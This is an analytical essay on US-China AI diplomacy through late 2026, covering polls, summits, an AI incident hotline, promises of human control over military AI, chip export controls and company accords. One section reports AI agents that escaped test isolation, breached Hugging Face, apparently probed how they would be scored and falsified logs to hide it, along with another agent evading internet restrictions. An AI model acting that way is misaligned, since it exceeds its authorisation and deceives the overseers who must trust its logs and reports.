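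Republicans and Democrats are about equally worried about AI. In a Pew survey of June 2025, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about it. On abortion, which has divided the parties for decades, Pew found in 2024 that 85 per cent of Democrats and 41 per cent of Republicans wanted it to be legal in all or most cases. The much smaller gap on AI suggests that it had not become a test of party loyalty. The comparison somewhat understates how much AI divides the parties, because it sets feelings about AI against views on abortion law. Pew also found that 54 per cent of Republicans but only 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Republicans held the White House, so these answers may reflect trust in President Trump more than any view about AI.

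None of this shows that voters would support a treaty. In Gallup's survey, about four in five Americans also thought it important for their country to have more advanced AI than others. If 80 per cent hold each view, at least 60 per cent must hold both, so a president could cite largely the same people in favour of a limit or a race. These polls also don't measure what people would give up for safer AI, or whether the issue would change their vote. People who want strict rules may also distrust whoever would enforce them. Across the countries Pew surveyed, a median of 55 per cent trusted their own government to regulate AI, 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China.

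Experts disagree much more than the parties do. In late 2023 AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 14.4 per cent. Most of the researchers it contacted did not reply, and those who did may have been more worried than the rest. Barrett and Dannenberg's students at least knew that failure would cost them something, whereas an official who hears one adviser put the chance of disaster near zero and another put it at 50 per cent does not know whether failure would lead to any loss.

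Some of the most worried experts are themselves racing to build advanced AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who co-wrote the proposal for deterrence by sabotage, wrote in an essay published on 22 November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, reposted the essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Wang himself asked researchers to depart from the "default path".

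### Signatures from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable systems could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. The United States and China both signed, accepting on paper that the danger was shared, but the declaration did not oblige them to do anything about it.

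Later that month, President Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, south of San Francisco. The Los Angeles Times reports that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about setting up a channel for AI emergencies, and they authorised the talks held in Switzerland in 2024. At the talks, six months after China had signed a declaration about catastrophic harm, its delegation treated runaway AI as an academic question and turned to export controls.

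Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks the Chinese officials meant what they said. Chinese companies were concentrating on applying AI in factories, robots and other industries, so the American fear of an escaped superintelligence seemed remote to them. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes a suspicion in Washington that the talk of applications hides a secret AGI programme. Daniel Remler, who took part in the talks for the State Department, doubts that China fell behind by choice, and says some Chinese engineers have despaired of catching up. A government might call the danger theoretical whether it was focused on applications, hiding an AGI programme or struggling to catch up.

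The only agreement from this period came in Peru in November 2024, when the two leaders affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was narrower than a ban on AI in nuclear command, because AI could still sift radar signals or recommend targets. Sullivan valued the agreement as "a breaking of the seal" and urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but they did not seem very interested.

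In February 2025 about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on AI at a summit in Paris. The United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance used his speech there to warn against excessive regulation. Britain said it declined because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. A count of signatures would miss that the two governments had different concerns.

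Both countries endorsed the declaration at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, as did China and more than 80 others. Its commitments were voluntary, and much of it concerned access to AI and its benefits. The United States endorsed it even though Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the same summit that the country totally rejected global governance of AI.

The United Nations has tried to build more lasting institutions. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI. It also created an annual dialogue between governments, to begin in Geneva in July 2026. The panel could give rivals a common set of facts, which Wilkinson and colleagues consider necessary for governing any shared problem. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

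### Two warnings in 2026

The events of 2026 are the best test so far of Soares's claim that warning shots would change little.

The first warning came when Anthropic built Claude Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company withheld it from public release. Officials told the Los Angeles Times in May that alarm in Washington and Beijing had prompted quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel. In the same article, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that American policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks with China on AI governance. Within days, Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to hold such talks. China's foreign ministry confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

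The speed of the change counts against Soares's view. The American restrictions on gain-of-function research came only after a change of government. But an administration that had shown little interest in talking to China about AI changed its mind in a few weeks, with the same people in charge.

But the two governments were more afraid of others getting hold of AI than of losing control of it themselves. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the two countries would set up a protocol to make sure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the protocol would mainly restrain others, since neither government would have to build less to keep hacking tools from criminals.

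The second warning was closer to what Soares had in mind. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test would score them. According to VOA, they also falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data.

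Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah had expected warning shots to influence companies more than governments, and OpenAI's response partly supports them. It paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI paused further work on its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that it also shelved the October release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. These decisions probably cost OpenAI a good deal, but it made them itself and could choose when to resume.

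Soares's prediction therefore looks too strong for talks and companies but has held up better for binding rules. By late November 2026, the United States and China had not agreed on any limit on how powerful an AI system either could build.

### A hotline that nobody can ring yet

American and Chinese teams discussed AI again in September, alongside consultations on trade, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi then visited Washington. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet again by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. (Since September the Trump administration has used "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general.) CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*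 (2026) adds that the two governments also promised to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces.

The Chinese account of the White House talks, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), is vaguer. In it, Xi says the two sides can continue their dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, which must stay under human control. He also wants the two countries to draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other", which a Chinese reader could easily take as a reference to export controls.

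The words about human control are weak evidence that China's view has changed since 2024. Its Global AI Governance Initiative had already called for AI to remain always under human control in October 2023, before Chinese officials dismissed the subject in Switzerland. The phrase could reflect fear of an escaped system, or equally a ruling party's wish to keep companies obedient. How officials use the incident channel will be better evidence of whether they fear losing control of AI.

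Berkowitz notes that nobody has said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. VOA asked several American experts what the channel would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on a threshold. He thought an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would reserve the channel for serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would separate research accidents from deliberate attacks, and would want both leaders to hear quickly about any incident involving nuclear command.

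The first step is to identify whose AI caused an incident, and the Hugging Face breach shows how hard that is. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's own report, OpenAI did not find that its agents had probably carried out the attack until 20 July, a week after it ended. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, the White House could have been asking OpenAI for information it did not yet have, and Chinese officials might have assumed that Washington was lying.

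Reuters' sources said that by 16 November the mechanism had not begun to operate and the two sides were relying on direct contact between senior officials (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). That is not slow by historical standards, since the line between Washington and Moscow opened in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. But unlike that teleprinter line, which needed only someone at each end who could read the messages, an AI channel also needs companies that know what their systems are doing.

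Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that U.S.-China relations can support. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes it harder for either country to accept restraint. He still sees some value in talks that help each government understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks talking about risk is the easiest place to start.

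### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides would use the summit to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. Bucknall and colleagues ranked tests among the riskier things for rivals to share, so an agreement on testing would have been real progress.

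What emerged was a promise about war. The day after the meeting, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. He put it in several ways, which Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes:

- Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous for major military actions.
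- Neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

These are different rules. Suppose a general orders an attack by a thousand drones, which then pick their own targets. The attack would break the first rule if choosing a target counts as a military decision. Whether it would satisfy the second depends on what counts as a major action. It would satisfy the third, because a human launched the operation.

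No written statement released after the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention military decisions. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account says Trump also called for cooperation, but describes no specific safety mechanism.

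The presidents may well have agreed in private on what Bessent described, since neither wants a machine to start a war on his behalf. But officers cannot follow a rule that nobody has given them in writing, and armies have strong reasons to give machines more to do. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an enemy does. He warned that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. In September the American secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two Senate bills meant to preserve human judgement in American forces had not passed.

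### More rules on chips than on AI

While the two governments prepared to discuss safety, the United States was making it harder for China to build advanced AI. On 15 November it signed a declaration with nine partners in the Pax Silica group: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed to protect the materials, parts and knowledge used to build AI from theft and smuggling, and to guard the ports, power supplies and networks it depends on. Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, notes that the declaration refers to "hostile actors" without naming China. A Chinese spokeswoman replied that AI belonged to all humanity and that countries should not form exclusive groups.

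The declaration aims to keep AI away from rivals, but some of the same work would be useful for a limit that also applied to them. The ten signatories would not be enough for that because they do not include Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, or the Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the machines needed to produce them.

New American restrictions on chips followed on 16 November. Chinese companies had been able to get around the existing controls by renting computing power in data centres abroad, and the new rule is meant to stop companies headquartered in China from using advanced American chips this way. The Commerce Department can enforce it only if someone knows who is renting the chips. An agreement to limit AI training would need the same information, but China is unlikely to welcome a system built to shut it out.

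The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to develop its own chips. If he is right, access to American chips will become less valuable as a reward for joining an agreement. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, so access should still be worth something for now.

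China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the new rule, according to the Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire later in November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Each country can therefore hurt the other's industry, a balance that India and Pakistan lacked over the Indus. This might keep both countries in the safety talks, but it might also mean that a dispute over minerals ends them.

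So far, AI has not been treated as a shared danger. In 2024 export controls dominated a meeting about AI risk, but in 2026 Xi welcomed Trump to Shenzhen with a hug two days after new restrictions. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had suggested in May that the two sides discuss chips in separate meetings. Xi has reasons to be patient. In the Straits Times article *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) reports that the trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027 and quotes analysts who think Beijing would rather deal with Trump than with another American leader. A new Congress takes office in January, and Democrats have signalled that they will press for stricter chip controls.

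The two leaders also meet often, which makes it easier for each to respond if the other breaks a promise, at least while both are in office. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the May visit records a promise to support each other as hosts of the G20 and the Asia-Pacific summit, which gave them reasons to meet again within months.

### One rival at the table, or everyone

Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that might stifle AI. He called the technology almost completely good, with some bad elements that needed watching. The next day he spoke of joint guardrails with China, and he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. These statements are less contradictory than they sound, because Trump seems willing to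 make a deal with the one country that could catch up with the United States without giving other countries a say.

Xi has asked for the opposite. At a conference in Shanghai in July, he called for shared governance rules and technical standards. In a large forum, many countries that want access to AI would probably side with China against American export controls. So the two governments disagree about who should write the rules, and they have not yet discussed what the rules should be. Small bilateral steps, like the hotline, are a way around this bargaining problem.

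On 21 November, the day after Bessent described the promise about human involvement, a conference in Geneva on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

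Countries agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of experts will recommend whether it should be binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity, noting that in a General Assembly committee in October, 163 countries had supported negotiations.

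That is many more than the 28 countries that backed a ban in 2018, though the two figures are for different proposals. The supporters could write their own treaty outside the convention, as others did with landmines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. A change of position by the United States or Russia would matter more than sixty more signatures.

The next large meeting is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026), and Trump and Xi plan to meet again there. A White House official said in September that Washington would press G20 members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). The United States, as host, has also cut the forum's 16 working groups to four tracks. AI is on the agenda under innovation, according to NDTV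 Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*.

### What the companies promised each other

Companies could restrain themselves without waiting for governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including one from China, each promised to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a system if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman agreed, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Three of the four people Katja Grace wanted to talk to each other had now publicly favoured something like this. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together.

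The replies suggest where a joint pause might stall. Anthropic committed to the first step, an on-site evaluator, and OpenAI promised to match it. This step does not put a company behind its rivals. The second step, slowing down, would do so unless the others slowed down too, and no company took it alone. American competition law also makes it risky for rivals to agree to produce less, so the companies would probably need the government's permission.

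On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. Under the accord, the public might learn about dangerous behaviour from someone other than the developer. It does not set a common pace for AI development, and no Chinese company signed it.

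### Announced, operating, binding, verified

Announcing an agreement is the easiest part, so the table separates each announcement from what followed. The table is current as of late November 2026.

| Measure | Announced | Operating | Binding | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Later summits followed | No | Nothing specific to check |
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Not known | No | No |
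| US–China dialogue on AI | May 2026 | Talks in September | No | Each side knows whether the other turns up |
| US–China incident channel | September 2026 | Not by 16 November | No | Each side would know whether the other answers, but not what it withholds |
| White House accord with six companies | September 2026 | Too early to tell | No | Partly, if auditors get access |
| Human involvement in military decisions | November 2026, by American officials | Not known | No text | No |
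| Instrument on autonomous weapons | November 2026 | Two years of talks to come | Undecided | Undecided |
| American restrictions on chips | 2022, extended since | Yes | Yes, under American law | Partly, through licences and investigations |

Of the measures in the table, only the export restrictions that the United States imposes on its rival are clearly in force and binding. The comparison is a little unfair, because a government can restrict exports by itself but needs a partner for the other measures. It still shows where Washington has been willing to make companies give up sales.

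### Three readings of the same year

Sceptics can say that after three years of summits and two serious warnings, governments have produced a telephone line that does not work yet. Wilkinson and colleagues would add that the vetoes remain because no incident in 2026 hurt every major economy at once, as the financial crisis did. Their worry about disputed facts also looks justified. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that any AI-based attack "comes from" Chinese models, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on American ones. If the American and Chinese governments cannot agree on whose systems caused widely reported incidents, an inspector's report may do little to settle their disputes.

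People who think a shared danger is easier to agree on than values will point out that Xi raised Taiwan at the September and November meetings, and that neither government made the AI talks wait for an answer. The two governments could start discussing incidents without settling their conflict or liking each other's politics. Public opinion also supports this view, at least for rules in general. But nothing the governments have agreed to so far required much sacrifice, and it is easy to keep values out of a negotiation when neither side has to give up much.

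The third group, which blames rivalry, has the simplest explanation for that. They think the governments cooperate only where it doesn't affect the race. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump told reporters while announcing the joint guardrails. Bessent said that the United States must stay ahead, and that the promise on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". The record fits this explanation well, but rivalry doesn't easily explain what happened after Mythos. An American company had just shown how far ahead it was, which by this logic should have made Washington less interested in talking to Beijing, yet the talks resumed.
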